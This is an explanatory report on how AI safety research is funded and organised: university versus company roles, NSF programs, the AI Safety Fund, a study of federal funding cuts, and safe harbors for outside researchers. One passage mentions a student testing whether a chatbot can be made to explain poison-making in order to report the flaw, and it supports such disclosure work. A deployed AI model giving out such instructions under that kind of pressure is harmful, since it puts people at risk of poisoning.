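Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete with companies at building the most advanced AI and instead study questions that are too speculative or long-term for shareholders, check other people's results, and pursue "inconvenient questions". For example, a company has little reason to publish a study showing that its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Both work at the National University of Singapore, so they are defending their own institution's role, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

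Companies can also stop publishing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI publications declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the lab may have held back research for competitive reasons, and that its growing role in making products probably contributed. If companies did nearly all the safety research, one that stopped publishing could withhold results that others need to make their own models safer.

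But independence is useful only if researchers can do the research. Chesterman and Loy admit that the cost of computing limits universities' ability to do the work they recommend. Academics who lack access to computing may choose questions they can answer over ones that matter more. Sztipanovits and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2009, when professors invented problems to suit their methods.

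### The case against relying on universities

Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI doubt that academia can help much. In an online discussion about how to answer an NSF request for information, one participant described two versions of this view. In the stronger version, an academic who tries to do valuable work will almost always lose out to people who play the system better. In the weaker version, universities and funders distribute money and attention by a process only loosely connected to good research. The participant thought the stronger version was exaggerated but the weaker one described a serious problem.

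That participant also feared that some grants would do harm, and compared the danger to that of government-funded experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others worried that NSF would fund vague projects that were about AI safety in name only. One person suggested asking NSF to support only concrete work on how models function internally, a subject AI Forge later included.

The record of SLES partly supports the skeptics, since few of its first projects were about generative AI. NSF also made the first awards eight months after its call for proposals, whereas a company can assign ten people to an urgent problem within days.

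The disagreement depends partly on how soon people expect dangerous AI. Benton thinks there may be AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. A student who began a PhD in autumn 2026 would finish around 2032, far too late on that schedule. If the most dangerous systems are 15 years away, today's students could be leading the research by then, and a government would regret having neglected them. Nobody knows which timeline is right, so it makes sense to spend some money preparing for both. Universities can also contribute before 2032, because professors, postdocs and existing students can start work as soon as they have access to a model.

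### Grants from companies

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest example of companies jointly paying outsiders to study AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it with several philanthropists, and together they provided more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. To keep some distance from the companies, the fund had the independent Meridian Institute run the grants.

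The fund limited which projects researchers could choose. In the first round, it supported people it had invited to develop ways of testing models' abilities and risks. For later rounds, it set three priorities: identifying serious risks, evaluating ways to deal with them, and putting solutions into practice. A professor who wanted to study how competition affects a company's safety decisions would have been a poor fit for a program of technical research.

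The fund's publication terms are good because results will be public. But the fund pays only for research on model versions that companies have already deployed. Outside researchers can learn a lot from these, but not in time to influence the decision to release them.

Company grants can also make researchers less independent, even without any explicit condition. A professor whose students depend on money from four companies may hesitate to criticize one of them. An independent administrator reduces the problem, but the companies still decide whether to contribute again. A larger public program would give the professor somewhere else to apply.

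### What happens when private money replaces federal money?

In 2004, as DARPA retreated from open security research, the government cut the agency's budget for university computer science research from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more of that research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the cut as an example in its study of how university research changes when federal money disappears.

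They examined grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 to find narrow subjects in which federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40%. They then compared researchers in those subjects with researchers whose subjects had never had such a cut, accounting for differences between individuals and for changes that affected a whole department. Before the cuts, the two groups had followed similar trends.

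| What they measured | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| A researcher's total funding | Fell by 14% |
| Private funding, in subjects that received any | Rose by 29% |
| Publications | Fell by about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Fell by about 80% of the average |
| Chance of being named as an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |

The lost publications tended to be more basic and more highly cited, while the additional patents tended to be less important. When a private company owned a patent, that company had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected if funding and ownership were unrelated.

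Less money could explain why researchers published less, but not why they patented more. Babina and colleagues think the contracts explain much of the change. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or commercialize their results, whereas the company contracts in the study gave the sponsor broad rights.

An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money*, found that researchers with a higher share of federal funding were more likely to remain in academia and less likely to join an established company. Public grants seem to help keep people at universities as well as pay for their work. For an agency trying to build an academic field, this retention may matter more than the patents.

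The findings may not apply fully to AI safety. The study drew its publications from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research, and few safety results are worth patenting. The cuts reduced researchers' total funding, so the study doesn't show what would happen if private money replaced every lost dollar. And the AI Safety Fund promises public results, unlike many corporate contracts. But the study suggests that the terms of a grant can be as important as its size.

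### Who controls access?

A partnership with a single company may offer deeper access than a grant, but usually on the company's terms. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically come with tight restrictions and require the company's approval before publication. The company can also refuse access for research on questions it doesn't like. A partnership may work well for improving a safety method, because both sides want the method to succeed, but it is poorly suited to checking whether the company's public claims are true.

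AI Forge offers a compromise in which university teams can use companies' models and are expected to share their results, but the companies helped choose the research questions.

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give different groups of outsiders different amounts of data about how people use their models. Verified academics would see limited samples with private information protected. Accredited auditors would see more, under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Academics could then choose many of their own research questions, although someone would still have to decide which academics count as verified.

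The plan also calls for safe harbors, which would legally protect companies that share data and researchers who investigate them. Security researchers such as Eugene Spafford have feared lawsuits or arrest, and researchers who test AI models may share this fear. For example, if a student tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, intending to report the weakness, the company might not be able to tell the test from an attack.

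A good safe harbor would specify in advance what the student is allowed to do, such as testing with invented personal data, and how to report a flaw. It would let the researcher choose the question. It should also let the researcher publish after giving the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. Otherwise, the company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Protection for companies needs more care, because if it were too broad, a company could escape responsibility for harm by sharing the evidence with researchers.

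A legal safe harbor that protects researchers from lawsuits costs little and preserves their independence better than a partnership does, but they still see only a closed model's answers. The company may also close their accounts, unless the safe harbor covers that too.

### A PhD with time in industry

In July 2026, NSF announced a pilot program that combines a four-year PhD with research placements in companies. NSF will spend $47 million over five years, and almost three dozen universities and their industry partners will also contribute money. More than 250 students in a range of subjects will take part. NSF's contribution is less than $190,000 per student, or about $47,000 a year. That is under half of the $100,000 assumed earlier for a PhD student, so the partners' contributions will be important.

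A placement could give an AI safety student time inside a company with people who train and test its models, and a grant can't buy that time. The program would also avoid part of the mismatch between short grants and long degrees if each student's funding lasts all four years.

The student's independence will depend on what the university and company agree to. A company is unlikely to host a project that doesn't interest it, so it will probably have a strong say in the research question. If it can also block publication, a student could complete two years of good work and have little to put in a dissertation. Before the placement starts, the university should settle which results the student can publish and how long the company can take to review them. It could also keep part of the dissertation separate from the company's work, perhaps by having the student test the same idea on a downloadable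 model.

NSF designed the pilot to prepare more students for careers in industry, so it will probably do more to meet companies' need for staff than universities' need for professors. But some graduates may return to universities later, knowing much more about how companies build AI and whom to ask for access.
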